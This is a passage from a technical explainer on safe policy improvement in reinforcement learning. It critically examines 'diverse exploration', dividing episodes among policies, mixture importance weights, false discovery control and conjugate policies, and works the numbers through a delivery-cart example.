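where the constraint must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ in each round. The floor can be the performance of the initial policy or of the previous round's policy, in which case it rises as the cart improves.

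Ordinary safe policy improvement has only the safety constraint, which a learner can satisfy by never changing its policy. The objective adds an incentive to improve quickly, but it counts only the last policy. A cart that stays at 0.60 for nine rounds and reaches 0.80 in the tenth scores the same as one that reaches 0.80 in the first round, even though it delivers far fewer parcels along the way.

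The definition also names one policy per round, while the proposal is to run several, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Many policies perform about equally well

The proposal is useful only if more than one policy performs acceptably. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a four-by-four grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and finishes in the top right, receiving a penalty of 1 for each step. It can move up, down, left, right, or diagonally up and to the right.

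Without the diagonal move, there would be 512 optimal policies, because up and right are equally good in each of the nine squares outside the top row and the right-hand column. With the diagonal move, there are $5^9$ possible policies for these nine squares, or about two million. Cohen and colleagues scored each policy by the total number of extra steps it needs across all starting squares. For most levels of quality, they found pairs of policies that differ in many squares. In one pair of similar quality, the policies take different actions in all nine.

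They admit that as policies get closer to optimal, there are fewer of them and they differ less. Only 64 policies on the grid are optimal. They also expect little diversity in simple problems, such as a chain of states with the goal at one end, where every good policy moves towards the goal almost all the time. They think it is reasonable to expect some diversity in large problems, but the grid is their only direct evidence. Their theory does not explain how to find policies that are both different and safe.

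The count of 64 overstates the useful variety, because all 64 policies produce the same episode from this start if moves always succeed. Only the diagonal move is optimal in the three squares on the direct route, so the policies differ only in squares that an optimal agent never enters from this start. An agent that accepts slightly worse performance can also choose among 12 routes that are one step longer. A cart whose baseline is at 0.60 when 0.80 is possible probably has more room for such variety than one already close to 0.80.

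### One policy's data favour its near copies

In the two-aisle example, the baseline's data make it much easier to approve the 60/40 candidate than the better 90/10 one. Cohen and colleagues argue that a learner running one policy at a time therefore stays in one region of policy space.

Small steps can still add up to a large change, though, as when the cart reaches the 90/10 policy by way of a 70/30 one. The bias does more harm when no series of small improvements leads to the better policy, for instance when using the lift helps only if the cart also changes its route on the floor above.

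A candidate's own data are not always the best for evaluating it, either. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) proves that, if all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic, a given candidate's performance can be estimated with zero variance from the data of some behaviour policy. This policy can differ considerably from the candidate, so the bias towards near copies is strong but has exceptions.

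A single, more random policy may not provide the same variety. Suppose a cart has two vetted policies, one that always turns north and one that always turns south, and each route requires ten matching turns. If the cart tosses a coin at the start of each shift to choose a policy, it always completes a route. Under a single policy that averages the two policies' action probabilities, the cart would in effect toss a coin at every turn, and would make ten matching turns in only one shift out of 512 on average. It would spend most shifts somewhere between the two routes, and nobody has shown that this is safe.

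Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to vary behaviour within a round. They count *deployments*, the number of times a learner must install a new policy or mixture of policies before it can find a nearly optimal policy, when each deployment can collect a large but limited batch of data. They study problems with $H$ steps per episode, where $d$ known features determine the rewards and transitions. On the hardest of these problems, a learner that installs one deterministic policy at a time needs on the order of $dH$ deployments, because each policy explores only a few independent directions. A learner that can install a mixture, and draw one policy from it at the start of each episode, needs only about $H$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is roughly 200 deployments against 20, ignoring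 constants.

Huang and colleagues point out that such a mixture is formally one random policy with a memory of its first draw. The number of policies therefore depends partly on how a policy is defined, and the important question is whether the episodes in a batch differ. These results do not include a performance floor, which would rule out some policies in the mixture.

### Dividing the episodes

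Suppose $m$ vetted policies are available and the cart will run $n$ episodes, $k_t$ of them with policy $t$. Afterwards, the program will test $r$ candidates. Let $v_{jt}$ be the variance of one weighted return when data from policy $t$ are used to evaluate candidate $j$. If each trajectory's weight depends only on the policy that produced it, the variance of candidate $j$'s estimate is

$$V_j = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{t=1}^{m} k_t\, v_{jt}$$

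Cohen and colleagues want these variances to be as equal as possible across candidates, so that each good candidate has a similar chance of passing. They measure inequality by the average distance between the $V_j$ and their mean. A program could calculate the best allocation $k^*$ if the candidates were known, but they do not exist until the data have been collected, so Cohen and colleagues recommend an even split of $n/m$ episodes for each policy.

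Theorem 1 measures how far an allocation can be from $k^*$, adding up the differences in the number of episodes for each policy. The allocation furthest from a given one puts all $n$ episodes on the policy that had the fewest, which gives a distance of $2n - 2k_{\min}$. An even split has the largest possible $k_{\min}$, so its worst case is the best available:

$$\|k^{\text{even}} - k^*\| \;\le\; 2n - \frac{2n}{m}$$

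An allocation that uses only policy $t$ is $2n - 2k^*_t$ away from the best allocation $k^*$. Because the $k^*_t$ add up to $n$, a learner that picks its single policy at random is $2n - 2n/m$ away on average, whatever $k^*$ is. With 300 episodes and two policies, an even split is never more than 300 away from the best allocation, and a single policy picked at random is 300 away on average.

This is correct, but it concerns numbers of episodes, not variances. Cohen and colleagues argue that an allocation closer to $k^*$ has more equal variances, since the inequality between variances is a convex function of the allocation. But while a convex function cannot fall along a straight line away from its minimum, it may rise steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another. An allocation further from $k^*$ can therefore have more equal variances than a closer one.

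Convexity does give a more direct argument, without any distances. Let $D(k)$ be the inequality under allocation $k$, and let $k^{(t)}$ be the allocation that gives all episodes to policy $t$. The even split is the average of these $m$ allocations, and each $V_j$ is linear in the allocation, so

$$D(k^{\text{even}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} D\left(k^{(t)}\right)$$

A candidate's estimate may be unusually imprecise under one policy's data and unusually precise under another's. Averaging across policies lets these deviations cancel, and cannot make them larger than their average under the individual policies. The same argument applies to the largest variance among the candidates, which arguably matters more for whether an unusual candidate can pass.

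By Theorem 2, the average variance over all candidates is the same for the even split as for a single policy picked at random. This follows from the formula for $V_j$, because the order of averaging over candidates and policies makes no difference. Together, the theorems imply that an even split makes the estimates more equal, or at least no less equal, without making them less precise on average.

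Comparing an even split with a random pick may overstate the even split's value. Suppose the data from policy A give two candidates variances of 1 and 2, and the data from policy B give them 9 and 10. Running A alone gives both candidates lower variance than an even split, which gives 5 and 6. A learner doesn't have to pick at random. Daedalus, for example, runs the approved policy with the highest estimated performance. An even split protects against a bad choice when the learner has no information about which policy's data will be most useful, but a learner with some information can do better.

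Equal variance is also an odd goal in itself. A behaviour policy unlike any of the candidates might achieve it by giving every candidate's estimate a variance of 9, which is so high that the estimates would be nearly useless.

### When an even split helps and when it hurts

Suppose there are two vetted policies and two candidates, and each candidate is similar to a different vetted policy. The variance of one weighted return is 1 when the data comes from the vetted policy similar to the candidate, and 9 when it comes from the other. Both candidates have an estimated return of 0.80, and the owner approves a candidate if a one-sided 95% t-test gives a lower bound above 0.54.

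If the cart runs one policy for all 300 episodes, the matching candidate's lower bound is

$$0.80 - 1.65\sqrt{\frac{1}{300}} \approx 0.70$$

so it passes. The other candidate's bound is 0.51, and it fails. With an even split, the average variance is 5 for both candidates, their bounds are both 0.59, and both pass.

With 100 episodes, the single policy still gets its matching candidate approved, with a bound of 0.63. The even split gives both candidates a bound of 0.43, so neither passes. The cart then has no new policy to run, and the supposed cycle of growing diversity does not start.

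In this example, a candidate needs about 40 episodes per unit of variance. With about 40 to 200 episodes in total, using a single policy gets one candidate approved, while an even split gets none approved. With about 200 to 360, the split gets both approved and the single policy still gets only one. With more than about 360, both candidates are approved either way.

Real estimates also vary around the true value. Suppose both candidates are truly worth 0.80 and the estimates are roughly normal. With 300 episodes from a single policy, the candidate that matches that policy is almost always approved, and the other is approved 44% of the time. With an even split, each is approved 64% of the time. The split helps the second candidate but lowers the expected number of approvals from 1.44 to 1.28. The split gives the higher expected number only after about 440 episodes.

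### Weighting by all the policies that ran

Much of this disadvantage comes from Cohen and colleagues' estimator, which weights each trajectory by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the one policy that produced it. If a policy produces a trajectory that is rare for it but typical of the candidate, that trajectory gets a very large weight, even if another policy in the batch often produces such trajectories.

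Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, solved this problem for computer graphics. Programs that calculate realistic lighting average over random samples, and no single way of drawing the samples works well for every part of a scene. Veach and Guibas combine samples from several distributions, each suited to a different difficulty. Their best-known method, the *balance heuristic*, divides by the average probability under all the distributions. For trajectories, the estimate becomes

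$$\hat{\rho}(\pi_c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\tau_i \mid \pi_c)}{\bar{q}(\tau_i)}\, R(\tau_i), \qquad \bar{q}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \frac{k_t}{n}\, p(\tau \mid \pi_t)$$

The environment's unknown probabilities still cancel, but the program must be able to calculate the probability each policy would have given to every recorded action, including actions chosen by the other policies.

In the two-aisle example, a baseline shift with ten left turns has a weight of 357 for the 90/10 candidate. If half of the data come from the baseline and half from the 90/10 policy itself, the balance heuristic gives the same shift a weight just below 2. No weight can exceed 2, because the candidate accounts for half of the mixture. The average squared weight is therefore at most 2, compared with about 71 when the program weights each half separately.

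The variance can never be higher than with separate weights, because $1/x$ is a convex function. If two policies produce a trajectory with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the inverse of their average is 3.3, while the average of their inverses is 6. Applying this to every trajectory in an even split gives

$$\sum_\tau \frac{\left(p(\tau \mid \pi_c) R(\tau)\right)^2}{\bar{q}(\tau)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_\tau \frac{\left(p(\tau \mid \pi_c) R(\tau)\right)^2}{p(\tau \mid \pi_t)}$$

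The left side is the average squared weighted return with mixture weights, and the right side is the same quantity with separate weights. Both estimates have the candidate's performance as their mean, so the inequality also holds for their variances. The average variance over all candidates therefore falls, whereas Theorem 2 guaranteed only that it would not rise. The argument above for more equal variances no longer applies, since these variances are not linear in the allocation, but an owner should accept less equal variances if every estimate becomes more precise.

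Sbert and Elvira (2019), in *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling*, show how small the gain can be. For variances of 1 and 9, an even split and a mean of 0.80, one of their bounds limits the variance per episode to 2.21 instead of 5. With that variance and 100 episodes, both candidates have a lower bound of at least 0.55 and pass. With 300 episodes, and estimates that vary as before, each candidate passes at least 92% of the time, which gives about 1.8 approvals on average.

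| Data and weights | Variance per episode for the two candidates | Episodes needed to approve each |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour policy | 1 and 9 | About 40 and 360 |
| Even split, separate weights | 5 and 5 | About 200 |
| Even split, mixture weights | At most 2.21 | At most about 90 |
| Even split, each policy's data weighted by precision | 1.8 and 1.8 | About 75 |

The last row uses a different correction, which keeps the separate weights but gives less influence to data from an unsuitable policy. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows why this can matter with a small example, in which a system chooses between two responses, one worth 10 and the other 1. The candidate chooses the better response 80% of the time. There is one record from each of two old policies, an unsuitable one that chose the better response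 20% of the time and another that chose it 90% of the time. With separate weights, the estimate has a variance of 64.27. Mixture weights reduce this to 12.43, but deleting the unsuitable policy's record reduces it further, to 4.27. Weighting each policy's data in inverse proportion to its variance gives the lowest variance, 4.19.

In practice, those variances must be estimated. For a safety test, the program should estimate them from the training data, since choosing the weights on the test data could bias the result. *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (Lai, Zou and Song, 2020) extends this kind of weighting to problems with several steps and reports lower errors on simulated recommender systems.

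Mixture weights also relax the support condition. As Agarwal and colleagues note, only *some* policy in the batch needs to take each action that the candidate might take. Suppose a candidate worth 0.80 always uses an aisle that only one of the two behaviour policies enters. With separate weights, half of the data contribute nothing, so the estimate averages 0.40 and the test will probably reject a good policy. Mixture weights double the weight of the trajectories that use the aisle, which brings the average to 0.80.

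Later work uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) applies the balance heuristic to whole trajectories from several policies. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) similarly pools data to estimate long-run visit frequencies, and finds that pooling reduces variance even when each policy's data could be treated separately.

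### Different actions and different information

Even with the best weights, a second policy adds little if its episodes contain nothing new. Two neural networks can differ in every parameter and still behave identically. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks to imitate the same expert, then computed every state and transition each network could produce in its task. Some networks relied on different features of the state but took the same actions throughout. Running several of these would give the cart the same data as running one.

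Policies can also act differently without helping to answer the owner's question. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) gives an example in which a baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and a candidate takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The third action cannot affect which policy is better, because both take it equally often. But if the owner splits the trials between the two policies, half the trials go to that action.

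Without a floor, the best data for this comparison would come from a policy that takes each of the first two actions half the time. If the policy must earn at least 90% of the baseline's return whatever the rewards are, it must keep at least 90% of the baseline's probability for every action. By Wan and colleagues' criterion, the best safe probabilities are 0.36, 0.19 and 0.45. Their upper bound on the variance is about 23% lower for this policy than for the usual compromise of running the baseline 90% of the time and the candidate 10%. So when the owner already knows which candidate to test, one policy designed for the test can be better than two existing ones.

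A designed policy can also serve several known candidates. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the behaviour policy that minimises the sum of the candidates' variances. For a single decision, it takes action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \pi_j(a)^2\, q(a)^2}$$

where $q(a)$ is the action's reward and $\pi_j$ is candidate $j$. If the candidates are similar enough, the number of episodes needed does not grow with the number of candidates. The formula requires the rewards, which the learner has to estimate, and the resulting policy may be unsafe. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a safety constraint to the design for a single candidate.

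These designs weaken the case for an even split when the cart has promising candidates left over from a failed test. They do not help with candidates that the program will generate only after the new data comes in, which is the case Cohen and colleagues address. In that case, using several different policies is a reasonable precaution, but they have to differ in what the cart learns from them.

Cohen, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods*, show that random variation may not provide this. They consider an agent that runs several slightly altered copies of its policy and averages the resulting estimates of the gradient. If $k$ estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $c$, their average has variance

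$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1-c}{k} + c \right)$$

Averaging ten uncorrelated estimates reduces the variance to a tenth of that of a single estimate. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and with a correlation of 1 it does not fall at all. Estimates can be perfectly correlated even when the policies' parameters differ, if small changes to the parameters don't affect the gradient. The alterations are therefore chosen to maximize the KL divergence between the policies. This ensures that their action probabilities differ, but a large divergence can still come from choices whose results the agent already knows.

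*Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) defines diversity in terms of what is still unknown. It studies several agents that explore the same environment at the same time and share their data, and diversity means dividing the learning opportunities among them. In one example, each agent enters one of several long corridors and learns that corridor's reward only at the end. If all the agents use the same optimistic rule on the same data, they all pick the corridor with the most uncertain reward, and adding more agents reveals almost nothing about the other corridors.

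Each agent instead draws a random seed, which determines how it interprets the shared data. Different seeds send agents to different corridors, and keeping the same seed throughout an episode stops an agent from turning back halfway. In a pole-balancing test, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that adding agents with different seeds quickly improved what the group learned. Adding agents that all followed the same optimistic plan helped much more slowly or not at all. None of these agents had to meet a performance floor, so each seed's policy would have to be tested before a cart could use it. The policies that explore the least known corridors would be the hardest to approve.

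## How diverse exploration works and how well it has done

*Diverse exploration*, the algorithm that Cohen and colleagues published in 2018, runs only policies that have passed a test against a performance floor. To get variety, it trains many candidates on slightly different samples of the same data and runs every candidate that passes. The owner chooses an initial policy, the number of episodes per round, the number of candidates per round and an error rate. Each round then has six steps:

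1. The agent runs all the approved policies for an equal number of episodes and labels each trajectory with the policy that produced it. In the first round, only the initial policy runs.
2. The program adds a fifth of each policy's trajectories to the training data and the rest to the test data. Both sets keep growing from round to round.
3. It computes a performance floor from the returns in the test data.
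4. It trains the candidates on the training data.
5. It estimates each candidate's performance from the test data by importance sampling and applies a t-test against the floor, with a correction for the number of candidates.
6. The candidates that pass replace all the policies that were running. If none passes, the same policies run again.

### Where the candidates come from

The first candidate learns from all the training data. Each of the others learns from a *bootstrap resample*. To create one, the program takes each round's data separately and draws trajectories at random, with replacement, until it has as many as that round contained. Resampling by round ensures that no round drops out by chance. If the cart runs 40 shifts per round, eight of them are for training, and a resample leaves out about a third of those on average. Because the data differ each time, the learner may arrive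 at a different policy. Learning from less data can also make a policy worse, especially in the early rounds, which is why one candidate always gets the full set.

The algorithm does not check that the candidates behave differently. Cohen and colleagues mention that one could pick a varied subset by measuring the KL divergence between candidates, but they chose the simpler method to test the basic idea.

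The program then mixes each candidate with an earlier policy, as in the 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues. In the 2018 work, however, $\alpha$ is the weight on the earlier policy instead of the candidate, so a value of 0.9 means a small change rather than the large one it meant in 2015.

### A floor that rises

Thomas and colleagues kept the floor fixed at the initial policy's estimated performance. Diverse exploration recalculates it every round as a 95% lower bound on the average return of all the test data so far. This average needs no importance weights because the program treats all the policies that have run as one mixture. In the two-aisle example, 32 test shifts under the baseline give a floor of about 0.58. If the next round's policies have an expected return of 0.70, the test data then average about 0.65 and the floor rises to 0.63.

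The rising floor protects some of the cart's gains, but it stays below current performance because it is a lower bound and the average it is based on includes old data from worse policies. In this example, a candidate worth 0.64 could pass a perfectly accurate test and replace policies worth 0.70. This seems odd for an algorithm meant to improve quickly. One could avoid it by keeping the better policies in the set or by computing the floor from only the latest round.

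A higher floor also makes improvements harder to approve. With the owner's fixed floor of 0.54, the candidate that goes left 60% of the time typically passes after about 70 test shifts, or three rounds. With the rising floor, the same candidate needs about 240 test shifts, or eight rounds, because the floor moves toward 0.60 as evidence about the baseline accumulates.

### Controlling false discoveries

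Because the candidates share their test data, Cohen and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons with a method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. For each candidate, the program computes a *p-value*, the smallest error rate at which that candidate would still pass the t-test. It sorts the $r$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\delta}{r}$$

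It then approves the $i$ candidates with the smallest p-values. Suppose five candidates have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.060 and 0.300. With an error rate of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three candidates pass. If the owner instead split the 5% equally among the five tests, each candidate would need a p-value of at most 0.01, and only the first would pass.

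The method approves policies more readily because it controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of approvals that are wrong. It does not limit the chance of approving at least one bad policy to 5%. Suppose ten of 20 candidates are so good that they always pass, and the other ten are just below the floor. If the tests are independent, only about 2.5% of approvals are wrong on average, but the chance that at least one bad policy passes in a single round is about 24%. Cohen and colleagues' problem definition requires a probability of at least 95% in each round that every policy that runs meets the floor, and this procedure does not ensure that.

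How much this matters depends on which policies are wrongly approved. Most of them will be only slightly below the floor, because a much worse policy would rarely pass, and each gets only a fraction of the episodes. A policy that causes rare disasters is the dangerous exception, since a t-test can approve it when the test data happen to contain no disaster. If all the candidates are below the floor, the method does keep the chance of approving any of them at 5% or less.

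These limits also assume that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The candidates are tested on the same data, and nobody has shown that their tests meet this condition. Without it, the limit on the false discovery rate grows by a factor of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/r$, from 5% to about 11% for five candidates.

Cohen and colleagues write that diverse exploration will not do worse than a single-policy method when there is little diversity to exploit. This is plausible if all the candidates are nearly identical, because they then have similar p-values and pass together at close to the full 5% level. But if only the candidate trained on the full data is good and nine others are poor, the good one must pass at the 0.5% level, which takes about 2.5 times as much data as passing at 5%.

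### Results against a single-policy version

Cohen and colleagues compared diverse exploration with a version of the same program limited to one candidate per round. That version is close to Daedalus2 with a rising floor. They tested both on Mountain Car, Acrobot (in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line), and the four-by-four grid with a diagonal move. On the grid, the learner searched directly for policies with a high importance-sampled return. On the other two tasks, it fitted a value function by repeated regression.

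On the grid, both programs collected 40 episodes per round, and Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. Diverse exploration had the higher average return from the seventh round on. Its trajectories also covered states and actions more evenly, as measured by the entropy of the state-action pairs.

| Result | Single policy | Diverse exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: final average return | 0.65 | 0.73 |
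| Grid: average rounds until an optimal policy passed | 22 | 16 |
| Grid: runs in which an optimal policy passed | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Grid: total return over learning | 605.0 | 675.6 |
| Mountain Car: total return over learning | 362.0 | 381.3 |
| Acrobot: total return over learning | 417.1 | 430.1 |

The gap of six rounds on the grid amounts to 240 episodes. Diverse exploration raised total return by about 12% on the grid, 5% on Mountain Car and 3% on Acrobot. These totals count the returns of all the policies that ran, so they reflect any return lost to exploration. In every experiment, the share of policies that the program wrongly approved was well below 5%.

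The difference in final return on the grid is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The difference in reliability is less certain. If both methods were equally likely to approve an optimal policy, a split at least as uneven as 45 against 50 would still occur about 6% of the time.

A bigger problem is that diverse exploration tests several candidates per round, while the comparison program tests only one. If each candidate has a 30% chance of passing, a program that tests one makes progress in 30% of rounds, and a program that tests five independent candidates does so in 83%. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from having more chances to pass rather than from more varied data. The higher entropy doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that the data were more varied. Separating the two explanations would require a third program that tests as many candidates as diverse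 exploration but runs only the best one that passes.

The tasks also suit the method. An agent can cross the grid in three moves, so the importance weights stay small, but they would be a serious problem in a 20-step shift. On Mountain Car and Acrobot, Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so each candidate kept 90% of an earlier policy. They explain that the regression learner does not account for the importance-sampled estimate, so its policies would otherwise have trouble passing. With less mixing, diverse exploration still did better than the single-policy version but needed many more rounds.

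Mixing with a larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights smaller. Suppose the earlier policy takes each of two actions half the time, over 20 steps. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a candidate can move these probabilities only as far as 0.55 and 0.45, so the average squared weight is at most 1.2. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used on the grid, the probabilities can reach 0.85 and 0.15, and the average squared weight can reach about 2,900.

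Heavy mixing also limits how diverse the candidates can be. If two candidates each keep 90% of the same policy, their probabilities for any action can differ by at most 0.1. This may help explain why the gain was largest on the grid, where $\alpha$ was 0.3, although the tasks and learners also differed. Larger changes can build up if each round mixes in a policy from the previous round. With 90% kept each round, the initial policy's share falls to about 35% after ten rounds.

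The low error rates in these experiments are encouraging, but no proof guarantees them. The t-test relies on a normal approximation, and after the first change of policy the test data are no longer independent of the candidates, as in Daedalus2. Heavy mixing probably helped keep errors rare, since a policy that mostly copies an acceptable one seldom performs far below the floor.

### A later test with equal numbers of policies

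Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2018 experiments. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), from the engineering company Siemens, ran the closest later test in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*. They trained ten policies per round, with or without a reward for differing from one another, and ran all ten in both cases, so their comparison separates the effect of diversity from the effect of having more policies.

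Their program fits a model of the system to all the data so far, then trains the policies inside that model. The training objective has three parts: the predicted reward, a penalty for actions that the recorded policies would rarely have taken, and a bonus for diversity. The bonus is the smallest distance between the trajectories of any two policies. Najib and colleagues don't use the average distance because one unusual policy could raise it even if the others were all alike. One of the ten policies gets no diversity bonus, so it is trained only for reward and safety.

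Najib and colleagues tested the method on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with typical difficulties of industrial control, such as hidden variables. In the first experiment, a hard limit on three of the system's settings replaced the penalty. The initial data had an average cost of 216.5 (lower is better). After one round, the policies trained without the diversity bonus had a slightly lower cost (203.5) than those trained with it (204.3). One would expect no benefit yet, because the varied data had not come in. After four rounds, the cost was 182.7 with the bonus and 188.9 without it. The model's predictions were also more accurate with the bonus, which they attribute to the more varied data.

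The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The standard errors after four rounds were 1.2 and 4.8, so the gap of 6.2 is about 1.3 times its standard error. A second experiment replaced the hard limit with the penalty. It ended at 194.0 with the bonus and 196.8 without it, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty. Najib and colleagues suggest that the penalty itself encourages diversity, because it is weaker where the recorded actions vary more.

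These costs are for the one policy that gets no diversity bonus. The other nine may have performed worse while they collected data, and an owner would have to pay for that too. Policies also run without first having to pass a statistical test. The hard limit protects the system only if an expert has set it correctly and the policy's actions affect the limited settings in a known linear way.

*Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) also supports the premise that using one policy per batch is a handicap. It describes data from a fixed policy in each batch as much lower in quality and diversity than data from an agent that learns continually. Its remedy is to add information from a teacher, such as demonstrations or corrected actions. This could also help when no varied set of safe policies is available.

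### Conjugate policies for neural networks

Importance weights over whole episodes are impractical for most robots that learn with neural networks, so in 2019 Cohen and colleagues adapted diverse exploration to policy gradient methods, where a main policy improves in small steps. The agent runs the main policy along with slightly altered copies, and the average of their gradient estimates is more accurate if the estimates are less correlated.

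Each gradient estimate depends on the *score*, the direction in parameter space that would make an action more likely. Identical policies have the same score for an action, so errors from the choice of actions tend to repeat. Cohen and colleagues show that for small changes, the correlation between the scores falls as the KL divergence between the policies grows. The returns can also be correlated, but Cohen and colleagues assume that this correlation stays roughly constant because all the copies remain close to the main policy.

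For a small change $\epsilon$ to the parameters, the divergence from the main policy is approximately

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top} F \epsilon$$

where $F$, the *Fisher information matrix*, measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter. For two copies at the same distance $d$ from the main policy, the divergence between them is approximately

$$\text{KL}(i, j) \approx 2d - \epsilon_i^{\top} F \epsilon_j$$

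Two changes are *conjugate* if the last term is zero, and Cohen and colleagues call the resulting copies conjugate policies. The divergence between conjugate policies is $2d$, compared with 0 for identical changes and $4d$ for exactly opposite ones. Two large random changes can still have a divergence near zero if both mostly affect parameters that hardly influence behaviour, or if they affect behaviour in the same way.

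Conjugate directions take almost no extra computation. TRPO, the trust-region method on which Cohen and colleagues built, already uses conjugate gradient descent to find the direction of its next step. This produces a series of conjugate directions, which TRPO normally throws away. The 2019 algorithm keeps them and adds the opposite of each. It scales every change to a chosen distance from the main policy, the *perturbation radius*, and shrinks this radius as learning progresses, on the grounds that there are fewer good alternatives near an optimal policy.

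Cohen and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with ten runs each. They used 20 altered copies for Hopper and 40 for the other two, and each policy ran for 1,000 steps per round. They compared the method with standard TRPO, which collected the same number of steps using only its main policy, and with a version of TRPO that used random changes instead of conjugate ones. The performance figures are averages over all the policies that ran, so they include any performance lost to exploring.

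| Robot | Conjugate policies' performance | Total KL divergence, conjugate | Total KL divergence, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Significantly better than both alternatives | 53.5 | 38.1 |
| Walker | Better, but not significantly | 82.7 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Significantly better than both alternatives | 192.5 | 156.1 |

The gradient estimates also varied less with conjugate policies on all three robots. On Hopper, performance fell and became less consistent when the same number of steps came from ten, four or two altered copies instead of 20. The comparison with random changes is better evidence for diversity than the 2018 experiments, because both versions ran the same number of policies.

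The explanation for the result is less convincing. Both versions paired each change with its opposite. In the sum of the approximate divergence over all pairs of copies, the terms $\epsilon_i^{\top} F \epsilon_j$ for different directions cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total for $k$ copies is $k^2 d$ whatever the directions are. By Cohen and colleagues' approximation, random changes at the same radius should therefore have had the same total divergence as conjugate ones, so the measured differences must come from something the approximation leaves out. Conjugate directions still guarantee that no two copies are nearly the same, which may be their real advantage.

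The comparison with standard TRPO may also be too favourable to diverse exploration. Cohen and colleagues restricted the random noise in the robots' actions, so most exploration had to come from the altered copies. TRPO has no altered copies and normally depends on that noise to explore. Nobody appears to have replicated these experiments.

None of the copies has to pass a safety test. The perturbation radius limits how far each copy is from the main policy, but it is much too large to guarantee performance. It started at 0.2 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and at 0.1 for Walker. In the cart example, the trust-region bound allows a divergence of at most 0.00008. At 0.2, the bound would permit a loss of 152, even though no return can exceed 1. In practice the loss is far smaller and the copies performed well on average, but good average performance is not enough assurance for a robot that can break.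 The name "diverse exploration" therefore covers two algorithms with different safety properties.

### Other ways to make policies differ

Parameter noise is the simplest alternative. Plappert and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, limit how far the noise can move the policy, because larger changes explore more but are more likely to hurt performance. In the same year, Hong and colleagues proposed adding a *diversity bonus* to the training objective to reward a policy for diverging from some of the earlier policies.

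*Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (Cohen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) combines a diversity bonus with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions random as well as for earning a high return. Its measure of diversity uses a *discriminator*, a program that predicts from behaviour which policy is running. The algorithm learns separate policies that together cover all the good ways of doing a task, which a single maximum entropy policy would have to randomise among. In experiments it found better and more varied policies than the leading method of the time.

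All these methods produce candidates, so an owner could use any of them instead of bootstrap resampling and keep the tests in the 2018 algorithm. A diversity bonus would probably do more than resampling to make the candidates differ. It would also make them harder to approve, since importance weights grow as a candidate moves away from the policies that produced the data.

### Policies designed to collect data safely

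For a known candidate and decisions with a single step, the safe behaviour policy of Wan and colleagues keeps at least 90% of the baseline's probability for every action. With some data about the rewards, this constraint can be much looser. The policy $\pi_e$ then only has to satisfy

$$\sum_a r_a \left( \pi_e(a) - 0.9\, \pi_b(a) \right) \ge 0$$

for every set of rewards $r$ that the data still allow.

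In their example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the most informative policy takes each of the first two half the time. Suppose the data show that every action's reward is between 0.55 and 0.65. In the worst case, the first two actions are worth 0.55 and the third 0.65. The baseline is then worth 0.60, so the floor is 0.54. The most informative policy is worth 0.55, so it is safe to run. The upper bound on the variance is half what it was under the stricter constraint, so the owner needs about half as many trials.

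Wan and colleagues tested the method in 2,000 simulated runs for each of three kinds of problem, and on images of handwritten digits. It almost never fell below the floor. It also had smaller errors and detected improvements more often than the two other safe methods, one of which ran the baseline in most trials and the candidate in the rest. An ordinary A/B test was slightly more accurate when the owner would tolerate very little loss, but only by taking much larger risks.

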